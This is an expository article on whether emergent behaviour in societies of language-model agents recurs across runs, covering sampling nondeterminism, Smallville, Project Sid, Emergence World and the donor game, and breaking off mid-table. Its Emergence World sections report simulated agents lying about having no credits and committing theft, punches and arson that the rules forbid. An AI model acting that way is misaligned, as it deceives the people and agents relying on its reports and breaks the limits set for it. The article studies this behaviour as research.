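# Reproducibility of emergent phenomena in societies of language-model agents

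## What it means for a result to recur in a society of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a description of its situation, the model writes a reply, and the program carries out any action in the reply and adds the outcome to the next description. The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the memory, the tools, the order in which agents act, and the rules for who meets whom. The persona is the part of the prompt that describes who the agent is. An agent society is a group of several agents that interact for long enough that each becomes part of the others' environment.

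Researchers build agent societies partly as models of human groups and partly to learn how AI agents will treat each other once many of them act on people's behalf. They have reported cooperation, shared conventions, lasting ties and working institutions that nobody told the agents to produce. Many of these reports rest on a single run, meaning one history of a society from start to finish, so they don't show whether the same thing would happen again. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, call most published findings anecdotal for this reason.

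### Five gardeners and a water tank

In an invented example, five agents named Ana, Ben, Chen, Dora and Eli each tend a garden and draw water from one tank. Twenty litres flow into the tank every night. A garden thrives on one soaking of twenty litres every five days, and smaller amounts do it little good. Each agent's persona contains a name and the instruction to keep the garden alive. Every morning the program prompts the agents one after another to request an amount of water, and lets each post a line on a shared board. Each agent also keeps a file of notes, which the program pastes into its later prompts.

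On the first day, Ana, Ben, Chen and Dora take five litres each, Eli finds the tank empty, and the plants in all five gardens wilt. By the second week, each agent empties the tank on its own day and leaves it alone on the other four. Nobody mentioned turns, days or fairness in the prompts, and a single agent cannot have a rota. The rota is therefore an emergent phenomenon, meaning a group-level pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody wrote into any agent's instructions.

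Now suppose the experimenter runs the program again with the same configuration (the model, the scaffold, the number of agents and the starting conditions), and this time the tank runs empty in the second week and the board fills with accusations. It would then be odd to publish the first run under the title "Language-model agents invent rotas".

### Why two runs of one configuration differ

The most obvious cause is sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities using a setting $T$, the temperature:

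$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token has a probability of 0.869 at $T = 0.5$, 0.637 at $T = 1$ and 0.453 at $T = 2$. If each of the five gardeners independently faced a choice like this at $T = 1$, all five would pick the top-scoring token only about one time in ten.

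Sampling by itself doesn't rule out an exact replay, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output is determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. (Researchers also use "seed" loosely for one independent set of draws, as in "we ran thirty seeds".) Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, text and generator state stay identical, because at each step they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token.

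That argument requires control over the seed and the arithmetic, and users of commercial models often have neither. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for its programming interface, lists no seed among the request parameters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells users of the company's newest models to leave out the temperature. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023 but promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical". OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the seed as deprecated, along with the fingerprint that let users notice changes to the servers.

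Outputs still vary when the experimenter sets the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the top-scoring token. This is because computers round as they add, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The load on the server therefore changes the scores slightly, which can swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied.

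In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate test, a partly tuned version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models, so a team that runs an open-weight model on its own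 machines can now replay runs exactly. The problem persists elsewhere, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still describes relying on temperature zero as a common mistake.

Rounding can also change the output above temperature zero, even with a fixed seed, because a small shift in the probabilities can make the same random number select a different token. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a particular problem for agent societies, since a group's history is most likely to depend on choices between similarly likely options.

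The order of turns can also make runs differ. If Ana reads the board before Ben posts, she acts on less information than if she reads it afterwards. Some scaffolds fix the order, while others shuffle it. In the society that Alisch and colleagues built, an agent acts when a notification arrives or after thirty minutes without activity. Under rules like these, a slow server reply can change the order in which agents receive messages, and setting the model's sampling seed does not prevent this because it does not affect server speed.

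The model may also change between runs. Providers can put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Cohere's interface accepts a seed, but the company warns that model updates may invalidate it. An experimenter who repeats a study six months later and gets a different result may have tested a different model without knowing it.

### How one early message changes the whole history

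Most of these differences are tiny, and in an ordinary chat they would alter a phrase. Hydari and Iqbal explain why agents are different by writing the loop out. At round $r$ an agent is in a state $S_r$, which covers its goal, its conversation so far, its memory, its tools and its environment. The model produces text $Y_r$, the program parses the text into an action $A_r$, the environment returns an observation $O_r$, and all of this goes into the next state:

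$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

A changed token can alter an agent's action, which alters what the agent observes, so it starts the next round from a different state. In a society, the change can also spread to other agents, because one agent's action is part of what the others observe.

In the gardeners example, the tank is empty on day one by the time Eli's turn comes. In the first run, Eli posts, "I got nothing today. Could I go first tomorrow?" The second run is identical until the end of Eli's first sentence, where a near-tie between possible next words is resolved differently, and Eli posts, "I got nothing today. Somebody took too much."

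On day two of the first run, Ana reads the request, lets Eli go first and writes in her notes that Eli had day two and that she will ask for day three. Ben sees two agents asking for days and asks for one himself. In the second run, Ben reads the complaint and writes in his notes that someone is overdrawing and that he should take water early. He takes twelve litres, and Chen finds the tank low and writes down a grievance too. By day ten Eli's message may have scrolled off the board, but its consequences remain in five files of notes, which the program pastes into every prompt.

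Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, call this kind of cascade a butterfly effect and trace it from the single agent, through interactions between agents, to the collective outcome. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suspected a similar effect when societies built on the same model behaved differently across seeds.

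Different histories can still lead to the same outcome. In a third run, Eli might complain, Chen might respond by proposing a rota, and the group would end up in the same place. Some situations lead a society to one outcome from almost any start, while in others the outcome depends on the first few messages. Nobody can tell which kind of situation they have from one transcript, however closely they read it.

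### Five tests

The five tests of recurrence below are increasingly demanding. The first two keep the configuration fixed. The other three are robustness tests, in which the experimenter deliberately changes part of it.

1. **The same draws.** The experimenter fixes the seed, the arithmetic and the order of turns, and expects the same history to the letter. A pass shows that the code, prompts and settings on file really do produce the history in the paper. It gives no evidence about what would have happened with other luck. On most commercial models nobody can run this test properly, so in practice researchers skip it.

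2. **New draws.** The experimenter repeats the configuration with fresh randomness. If rotas appear in nearly every repeat, then the rota did not depend on a lucky message from Eli. This is the first test that bears on what the society tends to do, and how many repeats it takes depends on how strong a claim the researcher wants to make.

3. **A new model.** The scaffold stays and another model goes in. A pass shows that the pattern does not come from the training of one particular model. It is weaker evidence than it looks, since developers train their models on overlapping text, and four models that agree are not four independent witnesses. Results do fail here after passing the test before it. In the society of Alisch and colleagues the same pairs of agents formed lasting ties in repeat after repeat, more often than chance allows, but the effect beat the stricter of two chance baselines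 only with the original model and personas.

4. **A new number of agents.** Five gardeners can share a five-day rota. Fifty gardeners on a fifty-day rota would all lose their plants, unless the experimenter also makes the tank bigger, and then two things have changed at once. A pass shows that the pattern is not peculiar to a small group, at least within the range of sizes that the experimenter tried.

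5. **A new scaffold.** The experimenter changes the memory, the order of turns, the wording of the rules or the whole program. A pass suggests that the pattern belongs to the situation (five users, one tank) and not to one team's software. There is no end to the possible scaffolds, so this test never finishes.

The ranking is rough, since a rota might survive every change of software and then disappear when the model changes. Who does the work also matters. In a reproduction, a new team re-runs a published experiment, usually with the original code. This can catch errors in how the first team ran or described the experiment, but reusing the code carries over any bugs in it.

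### An event, a statistic or a direction

Two researchers can look at the same ten runs and disagree about whether "the result" recurred, because the word covers at least three things.

In the strictest sense, a result recurs when the exact event happens again, such as Eli going first, then Ana, Ben, Dora and Chen. Judging whether such a match is meaningful requires knowing how often it would happen by chance. Five agents can line up in 120 orders. If all ten runs ended in a rota and the order were random, at least two runs would still share an order about a third of the time. A researcher who noticed the match but had no chance baseline might well attribute it to Eli's natural authority.

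A statistic, such as the share of runs that end in a rota or the average amount of water left in the tank, can recur even when the events behind it change completely. Ye and colleagues give the example of a simulated social network in which clusters of like-minded users appear in every run, but many of the agents land in different clusters each time. The clustering recurs, but it isn't yet good evidence for any particular account of how the clusters form. An average can also hide differences between runs. If half the runs end in a rota and half in a dry tank, the mean matches none of the runs, so the researcher should report the split.

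In the loosest sense, a result recurs if the effect has the same direction each time, even if its size varies. Suppose that removing the message board makes rotas rarer with every model, by a lot with one and by a little with another. That is enough to support the claim that communication helps these agents share water, but far too little to forecast how often a particular system will run its tank dry.

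### A tendency of the group, or an artifact of the prompt

One run is enough to prove that something can happen, and sometimes that is all a researcher needs. A configuration tends to produce a pattern if the pattern appears in a sizeable share of all the runs the configuration could produce. If agents adopt a rota in a single run, that share could still be 95% or 5%. Alisch and colleagues argue that recurrence above chance makes a social pattern "a property of the population rather than of the run".

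To attribute the tendency to the group, the experimenter also needs to compare what the agents do together with what each proposes alone. If each gardener, asked alone, already proposes a five-day rota, the society has added very little, and the experimenter has measured one model's opinion five times. The claim about the group becomes interesting when the agents behave differently together than one would expect from their separate answers.

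Even a pattern that recurs in a thousand runs may come from the prompt. If the personas had described the gardeners as "good neighbours", or the rules had mentioned "five taps, one for each weekday", rotas would appear every time. More runs would make the researcher more confident without revealing the prompt's influence, because every run contains the same hint. The researcher could detect that influence only by changing the prompt.

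A prompt can steer agents toward a result in ways a human reader would not notice. Ye and colleagues separate changes to a simulation's design, such as who can talk to whom, from changes to its presentation, such as writing the same persona as prose or as a table, which should not affect the result. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with thirty runs per version, two layouts of one persona gave cooperation rates 76 percentage points apart on one model, while the same change moved another model's rate by a single point. A researcher who tried only one layout could have run it thirty times and published a stable, statistically respectable rate without discovering that it depended on the layout.

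A pattern that depends on the prompt is still a real property of the configuration, because the prompt is part of the configuration. For a company that intends to deploy exactly that prompt with exactly that model, this may be all that matters. But it is a problem when a paper tests one prompt and draws a conclusion about language-model agents in general, or about people.

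## What single runs show in Smallville and Emergence World

Many later agent societies build on Smallville, the simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues presented in *Generative Agents* (2023). Its 25 residents all ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long obsolete, and each started with a one-paragraph biography. The scaffold logged everything a resident perceived and, before each decision, gave the model the log entries that scored highest on recency, importance and relevance. Two or three times per simulated day, it also had the model draw broader conclusions, called reflections, from recent entries.

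The researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where she worked, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Then they let the town run for two simulated days. Isabella invited people as she met them, Maria helped her decorate and invited Klaus, and five of the twelve residents who had heard about the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Over the two days, the number of residents who knew about another resident's run for mayor rose from one to eight, and the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%.

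All of these figures come from a single run. The paper also includes a controlled experiment, in which 100 people ranked interview answers from five sources: the full agents, three versions with parts of their memory switched off, and crowdworkers writing in character. The full agents came first with a rating of 29.89, the crowdworkers got 22.95, and the agents with no access to their memories came last with 21.21.

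But the sample of 100 consists of raters, and every agent interviewed came from the end of the same two-day simulation. The cut-down versions answered from memories that the full version had built up. Park and colleagues chose this design because rerunning the town for each version would have produced different histories that were hard to compare. The design is a sensible way to test whether reflection makes interview answers more believable, but it gives no evidence about whether a town without reflection would still have held the party.

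The party run cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days of computing, which partly explains why there was only one. The researchers wrote that the robustness of their agents was "still largely unknown".

### "Can happen" and "tends to happen"

The party was a discovery in 2023 because it showed that such an event could happen at all. Isabella could have forgotten to invite anyone, and the guests could have forgotten to come. But as with the gardeners' rota, a single run doesn't show how often the town would hold a party. If only one run in ten ended in a party, a team that got lucky on its single run would have written much the same paper.

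The number of guests also adds little evidence, because the twelve invited residents are not independent trials. All the invitations go back to Isabella, and Klaus came because Maria asked him. If Isabella had dropped the idea on the first morning, attendance would have been zero instead of five.

In papers, a single word often turns a claim that something can happen into a claim that it tends to happen. For example, Park and colleagues wrote that telling one agent she wants to throw a party is "sufficient" to get one, which means that a party would happen nearly every time.

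### Which results in Project Sid had repeats

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put much larger groups of agents into the video game Minecraft and reported that the agents took up professions, obeyed and amended tax laws, and spread memes and a religion. The number of runs varies a lot between these results.

The evidence for professions comes from three simulations of each type of village, each with 30 agents and lasting 20 minutes. The agents all had the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village, and they sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and other roles. When the researchers removed the module that lets agents track each other's intentions, the roles became uniform and did not last. Unlike in Smallville, they ran whole new villages without the module, so the result is evidence about how the module affects a society. But three runs is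 a small number, and the reporting is a little careless. The text attributes a chart of what each profession did to three simulations, while the chart's caption mentions one.

The tax result comes from four runs of each of six configurations. Twenty-five taxpayers started with a 20% tax, and three lobbyists argued for either higher or lower taxes before a vote. Average payments moved in the direction the lobbyists wanted, and stayed flat when the researchers froze the law. In one run with anti-tax lobbyists, the agents cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Because the researchers supplied the tax, the voting system and the lobbyists, the experiment shows agents following and changing an institution but can't show them inventing one.

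The religion comes from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with instructions to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". They never downgraded an agent, so the total could not fall, and the steady growth they report is partly a product of the counting rule. The memes come from the same run, in which agents in one town talked a lot about ecology and agents in another about pranks. Because the agents' personalities were random and there was only one run, it is unknown whether a second run would have produced the same contrast.

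### Five worlds, one for each model and one mixed

The longest of these experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), also got the most attention in 2026. It simulates a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which are functions an agent can call to move, talk, vote, publish, pay or punch someone. Ten agents with fixed roles live there for 15 days. Their energy drains constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by pitching their achievements to each other. They can also pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have working tools for all three.

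The researchers ran this town with four models and with a mixture of them. They chose cheaper models over each company's flagship. The crime counts below cover successful punches, thefts and arsons, and come from Emergence AI's May 2026 announcement, *Emergence World*. The other columns come from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
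|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents started fighting within hours and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but neglected to keep themselves alive, and the last of them died within a week. The Claude agents committed no crimes and passed laws with 98% of votes in favour, but they also had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. This count excludes 11 false statements they made as part of experiments they had openly declared. In most of the 18, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some.

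Some of this behaviour starts in the prompts. In the Claude world, Flora proposed one of the first laws, a tax on inaction. Flora's role description already says that the economy should punish inaction and suggests taxes. The description of Anchor, the "conflict mediator", recommends physical confrontations, and every agent's prompt lists punching as one way to gain influence, with a warning that it is a crime. But the agents in all five worlds read nearly the same text (each prompt also names the agent's own model), so the prompts alone are unlikely to explain why one world had 683 crimes and another had none, which leaves the model and chance as possible explanations.

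### Why one run per model cannot separate the model from chance

Let $Y_{m,r}$ be the number of crimes in run $r$ with model $m$. It is the sum of an overall average $\mu$, an effect of the model $a_m$, and the accident of that particular run $e_{m,r}$:

$$Y_{m,r} = \mu + a_m + e_{m,r}$$

With one run each, the gap between the Gemini and Claude worlds is

$$683 - 0 = (a_{\text{Gemini}} - a_{\text{Claude}}) + (e_{\text{Gemini}} - e_{\text{Claude}})$$

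A single run can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of chance. Measuring the effect of chance requires at least a second run of the same model. That effect might be large, since other researchers have seen one model produce opposite outcomes in different runs of a cooperation game.

Crimes in a society cause each other, so 683 crimes are weaker evidence than 683 independent events would be. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back at once, and about an hour later Flora was threatening Anchor and stealing from him. A hundred crimes could stem from one quarrel that wouldn't have happened in another run. Deceptions cluster too. The 29 flagged statements in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Agents on the same model in the same world can also behave very differently. In the mixed world, Flora and Anchor both ran on Gemini, but 7.8% of Flora's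 actions were violations, compared with 0.6% of Anchor's.

The divergence between the worlds is weak evidence that the models caused it. If the model made no difference and every run were equally likely to end in order, crime or extinction, four single-model worlds would all end the same way only once in 27 tries. The other 26 times, the experimenter would see identical starting conditions lead to different societies and would be tempted to credit the models.

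Suppose the experimenter runs each model three times, and each model's three runs agree. If the model made no difference, that would happen in about one of every 6,561 such experiments. So almost all the evidence that the model matters would come from the repeats.

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied but the qualitative behaviour of each world was consistent. The published figures come from one "representative" run per world. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, the spread between them or how the team picked the representative one, and the team offers to release logs only for the representative runs.

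The report of consistency makes an effect of the model more likely than not, but it would be much stronger evidence if readers knew what counted as consistent. The paper's labels for whole worlds are loose. By its written criteria, a world that loses more than half its agents has collapsed, and a "dysfunctional" world still has its population intact. But the paper labels the GPT-5-mini world, where everyone died, as dysfunctional. Some counts also disagree for the same run. The announcement reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

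In June 2026 the code page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* listed a second season as "coming soon", with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. None of these models ran in the first season, so the second would test whether the pattern carries over to newer models rather than repeat the first.

### What a single long run is good for

Long single runs are still useful, because one run is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, and in safety work that is often the claim that matters. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no crimes in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. This is a counterexample to the assumption that an agent which behaves well among agents running on the same model will behave well everywhere, and it would remain one even if a hundred repeats produced no further theft.

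Length matters as well. Kade's thefts came on day 10. In the Claude world, the automatic classifier that searched for violations flagged nothing at all until day 10. A team that had spent the same budget on three runs of five days would have had better statistics and missed both. (The choice isn't always so stark: another team has repeated an open-ended world of fifty agents ten times.)

A complete log can also suggest how an outcome came about. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice before Kade turned on her. In Smallville, a resident named Tom remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the scaffold had retrieved his memory of the plan but not his memory of the party. An engineer can fix that specific fault, which an average over fifty runs would probably have hidden.

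The log can't show what would have happened otherwise. Only one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, Kade, committed any violations, and all of them were aimed at the agent who had burned the house down. Emergence AI concluded that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's behavior looks at least as much like retaliation. An experimenter could tell the two apart with several runs in which Kade is placed among agents who rob each other but leave Kade alone.

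The mixed world's crime curve has the same problem. It rises steeply and then flattens. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have saturated or that the population may have developed some restraint. According to the company's announcement, seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler possible explanation.

Single runs can suggest hypotheses. A good one from Emergence World is that aggressive models commit fewer violations among calmer ones. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed-model world. Another hypothesis is that a world's first week predicts how it will end. Both need to be tested with repeated runs.

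### From the authors' caveats to the headlines

The limitations section of the Emergence World paper opens with the words "Single-run claims, not model rankings" and asks readers to treat the observations as illustrations. But the paper's definition of its crime measure says that a high count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", which is the causal claim that the limitations section later disclaims. Emergence AI's announcement goes further, declaring a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability because the Gemini world was both the most conceptually rich and the most violent. A few lines later, it says that none of this is a causal claim about the models.

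Press coverage mostly omitted the caveats. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Fortune, 2026) ranked the worlds despite the authors' warning against doing so, and mentioned neither the repeated runs nor the disclaimer. It also left out the Claude agents' false claims of poverty. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) said the result was chaos "each time", though the Claude world had no crimes or deaths.

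In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported that the models were "inclined to commit crimes" because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. One run per model can't establish an inclination. The explanation doesn't fit the runs either, since the Claude agents committed no crimes in the full 15 days and the Grok agents were throwing punches on the first day.

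## The donor game and differences between runs of the same model

The donor game that Vallinder and Hughes ran in 2024 is the clearest case of one model producing opposite outcomes in different runs. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all three, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but the study still matters because it has five runs for each model and shows each run separately.

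### How the game works

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units of a resource each. Each round, the program pairs them. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. The roles swap each round, and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't give anything back to its donor. A donor can benefit from giving only if other agents later give to it because of how it has behaved, which is called indirect reciprocity.

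The program shows each donor a short record of what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner from that round had given in the round before, and the same information one step further back. The extra steps are useful because a recipient that gave little may have been punishing a partner that had itself given little.

The group does best if all donors give everything they have, which brings the average holding after twelve rounds to 30,720 units. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10. But each agent does better by keeping its own units while the others donate, and its goal in the prompt is to end up with as many units as it can.

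After the twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. The agents play the game twice per generation, because whoever receives in the last round has an advantage. Each new agent sees the survivors' strategies and scores, and modifies this advice into its own one-sentence strategy. A run lasts ten generations.

### Averages and single runs

Averaged over five runs, cooperation grew from generation to generation with Claude, hardly changed with Gemini and declined with GPT-4o. Average final resources also differed widely between the models. In the version Vallinder and Hughes published in 2025, the vertical axes of the charts reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

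Runs of the same model often differed. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs and failed in the other two. In several Gemini runs, it rose for a few generations and then collapsed. Only GPT-4o was consistent. Cooperation declined in all five of its runs, but it started so low that the change was tiny.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge in their results that Claude's success "is not guaranteed", but in their discussion they write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities". Three successes in five runs are too few to support "reliably", since they are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Even the contrast with GPT-4o is weakly supported if one counts only the runs in which cooperation grew. If three such runs were distributed at random among the ten Claude and GPT-4o runs, all three would be Claude runs one time in twelve.

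The models' initial generosity is a much firmer difference. Suppose every donor gives the same share $f$ of its holdings. If the donor has $x$ units and the recipient has $y$, they leave the round with

$$(1-f)\,x \quad\text{and}\quad y + 2fx$$

and then swap roles. After twelve rounds, a constant share of 20% produces an average of about 37 units, which is close to the top of the GPT-4o chart. The least generous of the five Claude societies gave 44% in its first generation. So every Claude society probably started out more generous than any GPT-4o society ever became, and a split that clean would happen by luck only once in 252 tries.

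The same formula shows that final resources exaggerate differences in behaviour. If agents always donate 50%, final resources are about 390 units, and if they always donate 80%, about 5,400. Donating 1.6 times as large a share therefore leads to nearly 14 times the resources. Compound growth explains some of the spread between the Claude runs, so the share that donors give away would be a better measure of how differently the agents behaved.

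### Punishment, other multipliers and a shorter record

In a second version of the game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. More of the Claude runs now showed substantial growth, although they still varied a lot. Gemini societies became much poorer because their agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, and their results changed little.

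Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to reach higher scores. But Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. A run has 1,440 encounters (six pairs, twelve rounds, two games per generation and ten generations), so this is less than one punishment per run on average. Punishment this rare can't have done much directly. The threat may have raised scores, since agents read in the prompt that others may punish them too. Or the five runs with punishment may have been luckier than the five without.

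The researchers also changed the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 and to 3. In both cases Claude's cooperation still grew on average, GPT-4o's still declined and Gemini's changed little, so the direction of each result doesn't depend on the exact payoff. When they cut the donor's record to a single step, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini. This would fit the idea that agents need the longer record to distinguish a stingy agent from one that was punishing stinginess. But a couple of unlucky runs could also produce this pattern, given how much Claude's runs differ under identical settings.

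### Is there a threshold of initial generosity?

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society will end up in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. The average donation in the first generation was 44% and 47% in the two failed Claude runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones.

This fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence. There are ten ways to choose two runs out of five, so even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. Five runs are also too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual effect, in which every extra percentage point improves the odds a little.

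Results from the other models make a general threshold look unlikely. The researchers compared the best run of each model and found that Claude's initial donations were not much higher than Gemini's. In some Gemini societies, cooperation grew and then crashed. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, Vallinder described giving all the GPT-4o agents a personality that he expected to favour cooperation. They cooperated far more, but he never saw their cooperation grow over the generations. He said these trials weren't systematic. There could still be a threshold for Claude alone.

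A first check of the threshold needs no new runs. The supplement to the 2024 paper charts ten more Claude runs with the same settings, but the paper doesn't report their first-generation donations. If the threshold lies between 47% and 50%, those donations should separate the successful runs from the failed ones.

Even a perfect match would not establish the cause, because the first-generation average is itself the outcome of twelve rounds of play. Two of the first-generation Claude strategies printed in the paper illustrate the problem. Both open with a donation of 40%. One then gives the average of the three donations on record, up to a limit of 70%. The other gives that average plus 10%, up to everything the agent owns. A group that follows the first rule will keep donating roughly what it did before, while a group that follows the second will become more generous every round. A society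 with several agents of the second type would donate more in its first generation and might also do better later, but the rule would be responsible for both the high early average and any later success.

To test the threshold properly, an experimenter would have to set the initial generosity directly. She could write the twelve first-generation strategies, change only the opening donation between versions (35%, 45%, 55% or 65%, say), and run each version many times. If there is a threshold, the share of successful runs should jump between two neighbouring levels. If the effect is gradual, the share should climb steadily, and if the opening donation doesn't matter, it should stay flat.

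She could also save the first generation of a failed run and restart from it repeatedly with new draws. If the society fails again nearly every time, the first strategies caused the failure. If it often succeeds, something went wrong later in the original run.

### Selection or drift

The growth of generosity is a little surprising. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a game with a fixed end, because an agent can gain by unilaterally giving less. A donor gains nothing by giving in the last round, so it should give nothing, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before. Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, which prevents this backward reasoning. But the six richest agents still survive, and an agent that gives less ends up with more unless others penalize it.

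Vallinder and Hughes think that Claude's agents gave less to agents who had been ungenerous. Generous agents would then have received more, survived more often and passed on their strategies, so selection would have made the society more generous. Alternatively, Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy whenever a prompt asks it to modify one, regardless of which agents survived, in which case generosity would rise even without selection.

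A bit of algebra separates the two. Let $a$ be the average generosity of all twelve agents in a generation, $s$ that of the six survivors and $n$ that of the six newcomers. If survivors go on behaving as before, the next generation averages $(s+n)/2$, and the change is

$$\frac{s+n}{2} - a = (s-a) + \frac{n-s}{2}$$

The term $s-a$ is the effect of selection, and $(n-s)/2$ is the effect of rewriting. For example, if the whole group and the survivors both give 50% and the newcomers give 58%, the average rises to 54% without any selection for generosity.

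The published evidence on both terms comes from the best run of each model. In the Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the GPT-4o run they were less generous, as the drift account predicts. Selection looks weaker. The more generous agents did better in six of the ten Claude generations, one more than expected by chance, and in two of the ten GPT-4o generations. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect "quite weak" and say that ruling out a bias in rewriting would take a further experiment.

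They also point to the growing complexity of the strategies as a sign that strategic considerations drove the change. But some of the added complexity could not have helped any agent. One tenth-generation Claude strategy raises donations in the final 14% of rounds, although the agents don't know how many rounds there are. Another changes direction after round 15, but the game has only 12 rounds. Selection can't have favoured clauses that never took effect, so they probably accumulated because each newcomer's prompt asked for a modification.

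Drift alone can't explain the results either, because a constant push towards generosity should also have raised donations in the two failed Claude runs. To account for those runs, the push would have to depend on the strategies that newcomers read, or selection for stingy agents would have to have outweighed it.

Other experiments confirm that text drifts in particular directions when language models rewrite it repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional algorithm that makes random changes did not converge in a comparable way. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models, and according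 to Gurkan and colleagues, properties such as positivity and difficulty settled towards stable values. These experiments make drift in the donor game plausible, but neither measured generosity, so they don't show whether it would increase or decrease.

### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that addresses this confound. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Agents lost money for wrong answers in one market and for every token they wrote in another, but nobody told them the payment rules. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts Claude had rewritten from those of the most profitable survivors.

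In the third, neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen others, so success did not affect which agents were removed or had their prompts rewritten. Each condition had ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
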